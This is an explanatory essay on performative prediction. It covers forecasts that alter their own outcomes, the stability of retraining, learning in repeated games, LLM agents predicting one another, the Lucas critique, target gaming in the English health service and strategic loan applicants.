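Retraining also breaks down when people act on a forecast only if it exceeds a cutoff. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted and give those patients extra care, which prevents the readmission. In a simplified version, every patient with a certain condition comes back within a month unless a nurse visits, none comes back if a nurse does, and the hospital sends nurses when the predicted risk is above 50%. A model trained on months without visits predicts a risk of 100%, so the hospital sends nurses and nobody comes back. The retrained model then predicts 0%, so the visits stop and the patients start coming back again.

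Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show how to end such cycles without assuming anything about how people react. The forecaster uses a learning algorithm with "no regret", meaning that over a long run its average loss is almost as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. She then deploys a random mixture of all the models the algorithm produced. They prove that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture brings about, so she has no reason to retrain. For squared error, retraining on the whole history instead of the latest month is a no-regret algorithm, and it uses the same idea as averaging the wheat prices.

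In the hospital, this method produces forecasts that hover around 50% and are just above the cutoff in about half the months. Nurses therefore visit half the time, and half the patients come back unnecessarily. This outcome is the best possible by squared error, but for the patients' health the hospital should send nurses every month. It would see this at once from a pair of conditional forecasts, one with visits and one without. The theorem removes the runaway feedback, but it is of little use to a controller who cares more about the outcome than the score.

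### People with memories, and controllers

People often carry over habits from earlier models, but the basic theory assumes that they respond only to the current one. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. One of its examples shows that memory can halve how strongly people can react to the model before retraining stops converging. Suppose the outcome is 1 + 0.6 × the forecast, and the forecaster always publishes the last outcome as her next forecast. If she starts at 1, her next forecasts are 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18, and they approach 2.5. If people also carry over 0.6 of the last outcome, her next forecasts are 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they grow without limit.

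Waiting for people to settle down before each revision would not help her in this example, because the effects accumulate while she waits. A forecast that is one unit higher raises the outcome by 0.6 at first but by 1.5 in the end. Waiting is more useful when groups differ only in when they hear about a new model. Brown and colleagues find that waiting then takes about as long to reach a stable model as not waiting, but requires fewer rounds of retraining.

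The reaction function can also change for reasons unrelated to the forecaster. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows for this by comparing the forecaster with a changing series of best models instead of one fixed target.

A controller chooses actions as well as making forecasts, so its policy can change both the rewards it receives and the way one state leads to another. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which retraining misses a better policy. A controller has two actions and uses the first a fraction θ of the time. The first gives a reward of 0.5 − εθ and the second gives 0.5 + εθ. If ε is 0.2, a controller that retrains will settle on always using the second action, because its reward is never lower, and will receive 0.5 a round. If it used the first action a quarter of the time, it would average 0.525. It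 can't learn this from current data, because the second action has the higher reward whenever the controller uses both.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the controller is penalized heavily enough for concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 (a reward next round counts for 90% of one now) and sensitivities of only 0.01, their formula requires a penalty weight of about 2 million. A controller under that penalty would almost ignore rewards of around 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well converge with far smaller penalties, though the proof doesn't guarantee it.

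For linear control systems used in engineering, Cai, Han and Cao (2024) find a milder condition in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*. If the system tends to settle by itself, a stable controller exists as long as the sum of the sensitivities is small enough. Stability doesn't guarantee good performance, however. In a simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining started from a policy of acting at random and stayed there because that policy happened to be stable. An algorithm that accounted for the environment's response kept improving.

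### How strongly voters react

Whether these conditions hold for real people has to be tested, and elections are among the few areas where researchers have measured how people react to predictions. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 members of a Pew survey panel a hypothetical race, described either by expected vote shares or by a candidate's probability of winning. People who saw the probability were more certain that the leader would win, and about one in ten mistook it for a vote share. In a second experiment, a game that simulated elections, participants voted less as the published probability moved away from 50%, while forecasts of vote share had no similar detectable effect.

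Outside the laboratory, estimates of how much forecasts affect turnout range from no effect to a large one. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. Exit polls leave very little doubt about the result, so this is probably near the largest effect a forecast could have. In American survey data going back to 1952, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than those who expected a close race. The forecast's own effect could be smaller, because people who care less about politics might be more likely both to expect a clear winner and to stay at home.

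Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues ran a more direct test during the 2010 elections for US state governors (*One in a Million*, 2017). They asked people how close they thought the race was, showed them different polls and asked again. The polls changed people's beliefs but not whether they voted. Experiments that sent poll results by postcard also found no effect on turnout, although nobody knows how many recipients read the cards. But telephone calls reporting a closer race raised turnout among people who answered.

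These numbers allow a rough estimate of how strongly the outcome reacts to the forecast. Suppose that when forecasters call the race a toss-up, 60% of each side's supporters vote and the leader's expected share is 52%, with a usual error of 2 points. Her true chance of winning is then about 84%. If a forecast of near-certain victory cuts turnout among her supporters alone by 2.5 points, her expected share falls to 50.9% and her chance of winning to about 68%. The published probability has risen by 50 points and the actual one has fallen by 16, about a third as much. That ratio is well below the threshold of 1, so a forecaster who kept correcting the forecast would soon arrive at the right figure, about 76%. The estimate probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that only one side's turnout falls.

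A reaction to a forecast can be weak enough to allow accurate forecasting and still matter a good deal to the candidates. It would have to be several times stronger to make retraining diverge.

### Prediction markets

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, now supply many of the probabilities that voters see. Unlike a poll, a market price can change because one person spends enough money. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) studied how such changes reach the news. Ibrahim and Zaki matched 173.7 million trades on the prediction market Polymarket in 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets. They identified 44,976 occasions when heavy one-sided trading moved a price by at least five percentage points.

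In the days after such a move, journalists cited the market's odds about 33% more often than usual. The same news could have caused both the trading and the articles, so this does not show that the price drew the coverage. A market's existing prominence predicted citations much better than the size of the move did. Ibrahim and Zaki also divided the cost of a five-point move by the rate at which journalists cited such moves. They got roughly $0.7 million to $1 million for obscure and prominent markets alike, because obscure markets are cheap to move but seldom quoted. The figure is an accounting ratio, and nobody has shown that a buyer could get coverage at that price, though a well-funded campaign could afford it.

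There is less research on how the odds affect voters. *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026) reports a survey in which market odds changed people's views about which candidates were electable. People can change their minds about who is electable without changing their votes. Nechepurenko, who works for a private company, describes the evidence on voters as mixed in *Price as Focal Point* (2026) and expects donors, party officials and journalists to react more. He also argues that only lasting price moves have much influence. The price of a Trump victory jumped 11 points after the presidential debate in June 2024, but four hours later it was only 2 points above its starting level. It also jumped 11 points after the assassination attempt in July, and that increase lasted.

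Nechepurenko says researchers would have to estimate how much the outcome changes for each point of change in the price. For elections, nobody appears to have followed the whole chain from a price to a news story to a vote.

Traders' reactions are easier to see than voters'. On election night in 2018, a flaw in the live forecast on the website FiveThirtyEight briefly put the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives at 60%. Westwood and colleagues note that the Republicans' odds on a betting market then rose above 50% and US government bond yields jumped by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Unlike most voters, traders had money at stake and minutes to react.

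### Holmes and Moriarty play again

In the cases so far, people responded to forecasts by a rule, even if the rule included memory. Holmes and Moriarty are harder to predict because each is also trying to work out how the other thinks. In 1944 Morgenstern and von Neumann returned to the story in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* and solved it as a game. They scored the outcome for Moriarty as 100 if he catches Holmes, 0 if Holmes gets away at the intermediate station, and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover and escapes abroad. In their solution, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 60%, and Holmes gets off at the intermediate station with probability 60%. Holmes then has a 48% chance of being caught.

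Each man can now predict the correct probabilities of the other's choices, but neither can gain by acting on the prediction. The regress stops because their choices are random. But this solution assumes that each already knows what the other wants and how he reasons. If they met every week, could they learn to predict each other from experience?

Matching pennies is the simplest game for studying whether a predictor can learn to be accurate while people learn about it. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose each expects the other to repeat his last move. If both start with heads, the matcher plays heads, heads, tails, tails and the mismatcher plays heads, tails, tails, heads. This sequence repeats every four rounds, yet each player predicts correctly only half the time, no better than guessing. A player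 who spotted the pattern could win every round until the other noticed he was losing and changed how he played.

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), John Nachbar proved that more sophisticated learners face a similar problem. He showed that for a wide class of repeated games, no set of strategies that the players consider possible meets all three of these requirements. First, each player can learn to predict any opponent who uses a strategy from the set. Second, the set is varied enough that if it contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations on it, for either player. Third, the set contains each player's own best strategy given his beliefs, since otherwise his opponent has ruled out what he is going to do.

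The reason is easiest to see in matching pennies when neither player randomizes. Suppose the matcher's best strategy is in the set. Because the set is varied, it also contains a strategy that lets the mismatcher predict the matcher's choices and show the opposite side. Against this opponent, the matcher loses every round. But if he could learn to predict every opponent in the set, as assumed, he would start winning against this one. So either the set contains opponents he cannot learn to predict, or his own best strategy lies outside it.

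Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). They added a small random amount to each payoff in games like matching pennies, where each player knows only his own payoffs. Suppose a win is normally worth 1 and a loss −1, but matching on heads happens to be worth 1.02 to the matcher. He is willing to randomise only if he expects heads with a probability of almost exactly 49.75%. If he expects a slightly higher probability, he will always play heads, and if slightly lower, tails. His opponent would have to play heads with exactly that probability without knowing about the extra 0.02.

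Foster and Young proved that for almost every draw of the payoffs, perfectly rational players never learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rules they use. However long they play, the predicted probability of a move is still far from the actual probability in a fraction of the rounds. Each player acts on his current prediction, and his opponent sees the action and adjusts, which makes the prediction out of date.

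### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved a much more hopeful theorem in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). Their players also start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and do what looks best. Such players eventually predict the course of the game almost perfectly, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The result depends on each player's initial beliefs containing a "grain of truth", meaning that he gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using.

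A player can learn to predict accurately even if he initially gives the true strategy a very small probability. If that probability is one in a million, the expected total of his prediction errors on the logarithmic scale is at most about 20 bits, however long the game lasts. This is the same as the total error from guessing 20 fair coin tosses. Because the total is limited, his expected error falls almost to zero after enough rounds.

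The theorems don't contradict each other, because the negative ones concern cases where the grain of truth isn't guaranteed. Nachbar's players have varied beliefs, and their best strategies are ones their opponents haven't considered. Foster and Young's players would have to give positive probability to one exact value in a continuous range of payoffs, but a player who regards every value in the range as possible gives each individual value a probability of zero.

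For two decades researchers knew of only small, artificial sets of strategies that avoided the problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, constructs a large one. It contains every strategy that a computer program could follow, and also the best strategies for players who regard everything in the set as possible. The players have access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even if that program consults the oracle itself. If a program asks whether it will show heads and then does the opposite, any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability and the program shows heads half the time. Randomness removes the contradiction much as it did for the forecaster whose wheat price jumped at $5.

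No computer can run such an oracle exactly. A program can approximate it with answers that eventually settle, but nobody can say in general how long that will take. The construction also covers only games that a program can simulate, whereas Foster and Young drew payoffs from a continuous range in which almost no number is computable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein have shown that mutual prediction is consistent in principle, but they have not supplied a method that a central bank could use to predict what its depositors will do.

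Even with a grain of truth, the predictions may be of limited use for control. Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict what will happen given what everyone in fact does, but not necessarily what would happen if they did something else. A controller who has always rescued failing banks may predict depositors' behaviour very well and still be badly wrong about what they would do if a rescue were refused. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found the same weakness in their setting, where players who always do what currently looks best may never find out that something else is better. Their proof of convergence to equilibrium requires players who sometimes act on a hypothesis picked at random, in proportion to how plausible it is.

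Most social interactions are also less adversarial than matching pennies. Drivers want other drivers to know which side of the road they will use, and shopkeepers want customers to know their opening hours. When both sides gain by being predictable, simple learning often works, because neither has a reason to change its behavior once the other can predict it. The impossibility results are most relevant to tax evasion, fraud, military planning and other settings in which one party benefits from the other's mistakes.

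### AI agents that predict each other

Researchers can now observe mutual prediction among AI agents, whose stated forecasts are easy to record. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, used a game in which attending an event is worth more if others attend. In one small example, six scholars decide whether to go to a conference. Attending is worth 1 to the first scholar, 2 to the second and so on up to 6, plus 0.5 for each other person who attends, and it costs 4.4. The fifth and sixth will go whatever the others do. Their attendance makes it worthwhile for the fourth to go, and then for the third, who gains 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1. The second would lose 0.4 and stays at home. A forecast of four participants is therefore the one that comes true if everyone believes it.

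In the main experiment, 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 forecast how many would take part at various prices. Compared with the self-consistent answer, they expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones, and their forecasts didn't converge on one another. Seeing the results of earlier rounds helped if prices had moved steadily in one direction, but not if prices had jumped about. Nobody in this game gains by being unpredictable, and the agents could have worked out the answer by the same steps as the scholars. They failed because of faulty reasoning, so the result is little evidence for or against the theorems, and stronger models may not fail in the same way.

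In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of simple games, using four small open-weight language models. Averaged over all models and games, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When each agent could first send the other a non-binding one-sentence message, the rate fell to 18.9%. Most of the drop came from two of the models, Qwen and Granite, and in five of the 96 comparisons messages made the agents less steady.

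Without messages, more than 90% of the Qwen agents switched actions after every round. They did so even in the game Harmony, where one action earns more points whatever the partner does. Most of the Qwen pairs that alternated there moved in step, so both got 5 points in one round and nothing in the next, when they could have had 5 every time. Anyone who counted the rounds could have predicted these agents perfectly, but the pattern doesn't fit agents that were responding to each other's moves. Lorè and colleagues point out that two players who started with the same action and copied each other's last move would have kept repeating that action.

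## Why do models of people fail when the rule they live under changes?

Models of people fail when a policy rule changes because their data come from people who expected the old rule to continue. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas made this argument against the statistical models that governments then used to choose economic policies. The logic is hard to fault, and the inflation of the 1970s fits it well. But economists who later looked for the effect in data often found little of it. Its size depends largely on how much the rule changes and how much people stand to gain by adapting.

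### A bargain that lasts one year

Suppose that inflation in some country follows the equation

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (6 − unemployment),

where all the figures are percentages. When unemployment is below 6%, employers compete for workers, and wages and prices rise faster than people expected. For 20 years the central bank has steered inflation back to 2% after every disturbance, so people expect 2% each year. Unemployment has moved between 5% and 7%. An economist who plots the two series finds the line

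inflation = 5 − 0.5 × unemployment,

which fits every year. On this line, unemployment of 4% goes with inflation of 3%. The government decides that two points less unemployment is worth one point more inflation, and it holds unemployment at 4%.

In the first year inflation is 3%, as the economist predicted. But nobody is bringing it back to 2% any more, and people start to use last year's inflation as their forecast for this year. They expect 3% in the second year, so inflation is 4%. They expect 4% in the third year, so it is 5%. It keeps rising by a percentage point a year as long as the government holds unemployment at 4%. If people keep forecasting this way, reducing inflation from 5% to 2% takes three years of 8% unemployment, which cancels the gain in jobs.

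These people learn slowly, since their inflation forecast is one percentage point too low every year. If they predicted it correctly, expected and actual inflation would be equal, and the equation would allow only one rate of unemployment, 6%. The government can therefore keep unemployment below 6% only while people underestimate inflation.

Adding last year's inflation to the fitted equation wouldn't have helped much. Suppose the central bank had removed only half of any deviation from 2% each year, and people had learned to expect the other half to persist. The fitted equation would then predict that holding unemployment at 4% takes inflation to 3%, 3.5%, 3.75% and eventually 4%. That is a worse trade-off, but inflation still levels off. Once people see that the bank has stopped removing deviations, inflation no longer has a limit. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, recounts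 that economists had run simulations on most of the major models of the day to see whether permanently higher inflation would leave average unemployment unchanged. Every model implied that it would not. Lucas replied that the simulations couldn't settle the question because they held people's forecasting habits fixed.

### Parameters that depend on the rule

Lucas wrote the argument in general form as

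y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is whatever the government controls, such as a tax or an interest rate, and ε stands for random shocks. The parameters θ describe how people behave, for instance how much of an extra dollar they spend. The parameters λ describe the policy rule that sets x. Economists of the time estimated θ from past data and treated it as constant when they compared policies. Lucas argued that θ is a function of λ. A new rule changes both the sequence of taxes or interest rates and how people respond to any given tax or interest rate.

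In the inflation example, λ is the share of last year's deviation from 2% that the bank leaves uncorrected, and θ is the weight people give to that deviation when they forecast inflation. Both were 0 under the old rule and 1 under the new one. The economist's estimate of θ was correct, but only for people living under the old rule.

Nobody in the example read a forecast, so keeping the economist's work secret would not have prevented the failure. Making the forecast conditional would not have prevented it either. Publishing the forecast "if unemployment is 4%, inflation will be 3%" doesn't change the outcome, because no one reacts to it, but the forecast is still wrong from the second year on. To be right, the condition would have to name the rule as well as the action ("if the government holds unemployment at 4% every year"), and the economist had no data from a country that followed that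 rule.

A model's good forecasting record is weak evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas agreed that the big models forecast well a few quarters ahead, but he thought this was because forecasters kept adjusting them. After a run of errors in one direction, they would shift an equation up or down by the average error. They also seldom used data from before 1947, although annual figures back to 1929 were easy to get and would have sharpened their estimates if behaviour were constant. Lucas pictured the model's parameters, θ, as drifting a little each quarter. If so, a forecaster who tracks that drift can be accurate about next quarter and still have no idea what the economy will look like after ten years of a different policy.

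### The price of a machine

A second example in Lucas's paper, a tax credit for firms that buy machinery, shows how large the error can be. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and a firm pays 14% interest. Having the machine for a year then costs $29, $14 in interest and $15 in wear. Now the government offers a 10% credit.

If firms believe the credit is permanent, they expect next year's buyers to get it too, so a used machine will also be worth 10% less. The yearly cost falls by a tenth, to $26.10. If they believe the credit will end within the year, they expect to pay $90 now, plus $12.60 in interest, and still have a machine worth $85 at the end. The yearly cost is then only $17.60. The same credit saves a firm $2.90 in the first case and $11.40 in the second.

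Economists estimating the effect of such credits had assumed that firms expected each one to be permanent. Lucas considered a case in which firms know that a credit is typically absent for five years and then available for one. Introducing the credit then raises the stock of machinery that firms want about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implies. (This is larger than the ratio of $11.40 to $2.90 because firms also put off purchases in years without a credit, hoping for the next one.) He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and noted that the ratio would be somewhat smaller if they took longer.

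Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of a policy if people knew the rule behind it. If a government writes a rule for the investment tax credit into the tax code and firms understand it, an economist can work out how they will respond. If the government improvises, firms have to guess what it will do next, and the economist has to guess what they expect. Lucas therefore wrote that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". This advice conflicts with the idea of protecting a forecast by keeping it private, because the forecast depends on people knowing the rule.

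### What happened in the 1970s

The relation between inflation and unemployment is called the Phillips curve, after A. W. Phillips, who plotted it for Britain in 1958. It held up well in the United States through the 1960s, when unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969 and inflation rose from 1% to about 5.5%. Both were higher by 1975, with unemployment at 8.5% and inflation at about 9%, and in 1980 they were 7.1% and 13.5%. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned in the late 1960s that the curve would shift once people came to expect inflation. Lucas observed that fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the start of the inflation but missed the shift that followed it.

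Many Keynesian economists thought that oil shocks explained most of what had happened. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and more than doubled again at the end of the decade, and more expensive oil can raise inflation and unemployment together without any change in how people form expectations. The shocks probably do explain a good part of the peaks, but the curve had moved before the first shock. Inflation rose from under 2% in 1965 to nearly 6% in 1970, even though unemployment was similar in both years, at 4.5% and 4.9%.

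The fall in inflation also resembled the example. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised interest rates sharply under Paul Volcker from 1979. Unemployment averaged 9.7% in 1982, and by 1983 inflation had fallen to about 3%.

### Tests that found little

If Lucas was right, a model that ignores expectations should have gone wrong when Volcker changed the Federal Reserve's rule in 1979. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested this on American data from 1966 to 1997, using a backward-looking model that predicts inflation and output from their recent values and recent interest rates. They fitted the model separately to the years before and after the change. If behaviour had stayed the same, chance would have produced differences as large as those they found between 35% and 66% of the time, depending on where they ended the later period, and 19% of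 the time when they also allowed for breaks in 1982 and 1987. They therefore had no reason, on these tests, to think the model had broken.

Models in which people look ahead, which economists had developed in response to Lucas, did worse than the backward-looking model. For the simplest of them, chance would produce such large differences less than once in 40 million samples. That model had fitted poorly from the start, and the whole shift was in the average levels of inflation and output. The backward-looking model also showed signs of a break. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the data pick the date, they found a break in 1983 that chance would produce about 2% of the time.

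The backward-looking model they tested already included the main lesson of the 1970s. In its equation for inflation, the weights on the previous four quarters of inflation add up to 0.98, so almost all of any rise carries over, much as it did in the example when people expected last year's inflation to continue. The equation therefore implies almost no lasting gain in jobs from a fixed amount of extra inflation, whereas the Phillips curves of the 1960s implied that there would be one. Its stability after 1979 shows that a second change of rule did less damage, but this isn't evidence for the models that Lucas criticised.

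Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which people look ahead, so that Lucas's argument applies by construction. Halfway through each simulated history, he changed the central bank's rule by about as much as economists think the Federal Reserve changed its own. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the results and tested whether the change had broken it. The test reports a break 5% of the time even when there is none. He ran 5,000 histories for each combination of economy and rules, and the test typically reported a break in only about 6% of them, and never in more than 16%.

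Rudebusch also looked at the fitted coefficients themselves and found that they hardly moved from one rule to another. So the effect in his simulated economies really was small, and the test hadn't just been too weak to detect a large one. The effect grew considerably when he made spending more sensitive to interest rates, since people have more reason to care about the central bank's rule if interest rates matter a lot to them.

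### Is the test or the effect weak?

In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) simulated an economy in which the critique mattered a good deal, but the usual test could not detect it in samples as short as the ones economists have. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's type of model reproduces actual business cycles badly, and that the central bank in his simulation followed rules for the money supply, which are hard to interpret for much of the period.

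Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, then found a fault in the test, which assumes that the random disturbances in the data are equally large before and after the rule changes. In their simulations, better policy shrank the disturbances in inflation and output by more than half, and this hid the change in behaviour. The standard test found a break in the equations for inflation and output at most 10% of the time. When Lubik and Surico allowed for the smaller disturbances, they found a break about five times as often. The same correction overturned the finding of stability in actual American data.

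Lubik and Surico also simulated a larger change of rule than Rudebusch did. Estimates for the 1960s and 1970s suggest that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by only about 0.8 points for each point of inflation. In theory, such a weak response allows many paths of inflation, each of which comes true if people expect it. Rudebusch strengthened the response in his early rules to rule this out. Lubik and Surico kept the weak response, so their change of rule also eliminated the alternative paths. When they simulated a milder change, from a firm response to a firmer one, correcting the test made less difference.

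The dispute is therefore partly about how big the 1979 change was. Both sides' results are consistent with a model losing little accuracy when a familiar rule is moderately revised, but neither set shows that a model would stay accurate after a change as drastic as the one in the inflation example, where the bank gave up controlling inflation altogether.

Economists hoped to avoid the problem by modelling people's wants and constraints, which they assumed would stay the same when policy changed. This has worked only in part. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2007) estimated a model of this kind on American data and found strong evidence that its supposedly fixed parameters had changed over time.

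### Small surprises and credible announcements

According to *Monetary Policy Models*, many economists took the critique to mean that they could compare only standing rules and could not usefully advise a central bank on next month's interest rate. But in 2003 Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued that a policy move can be too modest to change people's beliefs about the rule. As long as people think the old rule still applies, they behave as they did before, and the old model's predictions hold.

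Whether a move is modest depends on what people are used to. Suppose a central bank's rate decisions usually differ from what its rule implies by about a quarter of a percentage point in either direction. If these deviations follow a bell curve, the rate will be at least a quarter-point above the rule about one time in six, and people won't see much significance in a single case. Four in a row would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, so people would reasonably conclude that the bank had changed its rule. In the inflation example, a single year of 4% unemployment might have seemed like a modest move, and the old equation predicted that year correctly.

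Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed in 2023 how to predict the effects of a new rule without assuming that people fail to notice it. Their method works for models in which people care only about the interest rates they expect, regardless of why they expect them, and in which the effects of rate changes are proportional to their size and can be added together. Suppose that in the past a surprise one-point increase for this quarter lowered inflation by 0.2 points, and a surprise announcement of a one-point increase for next quarter lowered it by 0.3. A new rule that calls for one extra point now and half a point next quarter should then lower inflation by 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 points. The past measurements already include the effects of changed expectations, because the announcements changed what people expected. But a forecaster needs a separate measurement for each part of the future path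 of interest rates, and central banks have seldom made announcements that were both surprising and unrelated to the state of the economy.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) compares the two approaches for an American policymaker who, at the start of 2006, has to choose a path for interest rates over the next eight quarters using only the data available then. If she relies on surprises, then under their method she should set rates much higher than the Federal Reserve did. But she would have to surprise people by large amounts for several quarters in a row, and Kitagawa and Martinalli concede that this makes it less credible that people would keep being surprised. If she announces the path instead, she should raise rates moderately and then cut them. Kitagawa and Martinalli could use only three kinds of past policy shock for this second case, so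 the announcement controls the expected path only partly.

Their paper also measures the loss from the usual practice of treating estimated responses as exact, relative to a policymaker who knows the true responses. In simulations where policymakers relied on surprises, the typical loss was almost eight times as large for one who treated the estimates as exact as for one who allowed for their uncertainty. Where they relied on announcements, it was about three times as large. So even where people's reaction to the rule isn't a problem, the choice of policy can depend heavily on estimates that are not very precise.

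### Stock-market patterns that became public

People can also change their behaviour because they learn of a previously unnoticed pattern. Finance journals have published many variables that predict which stocks will do well, such as a firm's size or its recent returns. An investor who relies on one of these assumes that the market will treat such stocks as it did before the article came out.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 such variables from 80 studies. For each one, they formed a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the worst. They then compared the portfolios' returns over three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of its data and its publication (nearly five on average), and the years after publication up to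 2013. The middle period is informative because a pattern that was a fluke, found by trying many variables, should fade as soon as the study's data end, before anyone has read about it.

The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original data. Returns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference of 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the pattern and traded on it. They consider this a minimum because some investors will have seen a draft before publication. Trading in the relevant stocks also rose after publication, and returns fell most for the patterns that were cheapest to exploit, which further suggests that investors were responding.

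An investor who used the average pattern after publication still earned about 0.26% a month before trading costs. The estimates have changed as McLean and Pontiff extended their sample. Their 2013 draft covered 82 variables and put the fall in returns at about 10% after the data ended and 35% after publication.

The effect may be confined to one country. *Anomalies Across the Globe* (2020), by Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller, examined 241 patterns in 39 national stock markets and found that returns reliably fell after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere can read the same journals, so knowledge of a pattern can't be enough to remove it. Someone also has to be able to trade on it cheaply and on a large scale. Similarly, when a policy changes, people may understand the new rule and still carry on as before because adapting would cost them too much.

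### Ambulances that arrive in eight minutes

People adapt most strongly to a rule that rewards them for a number they report themselves. From 2001 to 2005 the British government rated each organisation in the English health service from zero to three stars, largely on whether it met certain targets. Managers of organisations with no stars risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

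Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, but reported performance jumped when the target began to count heavily towards services' star ratings. Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Accurate response times should tail off smoothly, but some services recorded a great many calls at just under eight minutes and very few at just over. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times to get them under the limit. Services also had some discretion over which calls to classify as life-threatening, and the proportion they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

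Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. The share who waited longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood cite reports that some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring, and that some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, where their wait did not yet count. At an eye hospital in Bristol, managers met a target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which nobody counted. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

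Waits for emergency care probably did get shorter, since a fall from 23% to 5% is large and many hospitals reorganised their work to achieve it. But officials couldn't tell how much of the reported improvement was real, because their evidence was the same figures that managers had reason to alter. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when authorities use it for control. In Lucas's notation, the part of θ that changed was the relation between recorded and actual waiting times. A forecast could have correctly predicted how many lives faster ambulances would save and still have greatly overestimated how many the target would save.

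### Learning how people will respond

A bank evaluating a new lending policy may prefer to use records made under the old one, because bad loans are expensive. But applicants alter their finances to suit whichever policy is in force, so those records describe people who were trying to satisfy the old policy. The bank could instead introduce the new policy and retrain its model on the people who then apply. With repeated retraining, the model stabilizes if applicants don't react too strongly to its changes. Sometimes a controller can also measure how people adapt before it changes the rule.

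*Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the bank keep its policy private and give each rejected applicant a few suggestions, each with the chance of approval it would bring. The applicant can follow one and reapply. The bank then sees her finances before and after the change, and her choice shows how much effort she is willing to make.

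Suppose a rejected loan applicant has a 30% chance of approval if she reapplies without changing anything. She could pay off a small debt, which takes one unit of effort and raises her chance to 50%, or a large one, which takes three units and raises it to 60%. Let α be how much she dislikes a unit of effort, measured on the same scale as the chance of approval. If she pays off the small debt, she must prefer that to doing nothing, so 0.5 − α > 0.3 and α is below 0.2. She must also prefer it to paying off the large debt, so 0.5 − α > 0.6 − 3α and α is above 0.05. The bank can use thousands of such choices to estimate how α varies across its customers and predict what they would do under a policy it has never used.

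Vo and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the estimate approaches the true value of the new policy as the data grow. This happened in their simulations, but a version with the wrong figures for α did not approach the true value, however much data it had. When they added 1,000 applicants who ignored the suggestions and changed their finances at random, the estimates were biased, but less so as the number of ordinary applicants increased. One test used a German credit data set, artificially enlarged from 1,000 records. The responses were simulated in every test, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on people.

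The method depends on conditions that the English health targets lacked. The bank sees applicants before they adapt, and their changes are real, so a customer who has paid off a debt is as good a risk as her new record indicates. If customers could hide the debt instead, the bank would predict their applications correctly and still lose money on the loans. People also have to choose from the options on the list, whereas an ambulance service that alters its recorded response times is using an option that no one in the ministry would have listed.

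### Which changes of rule are safe to predict?

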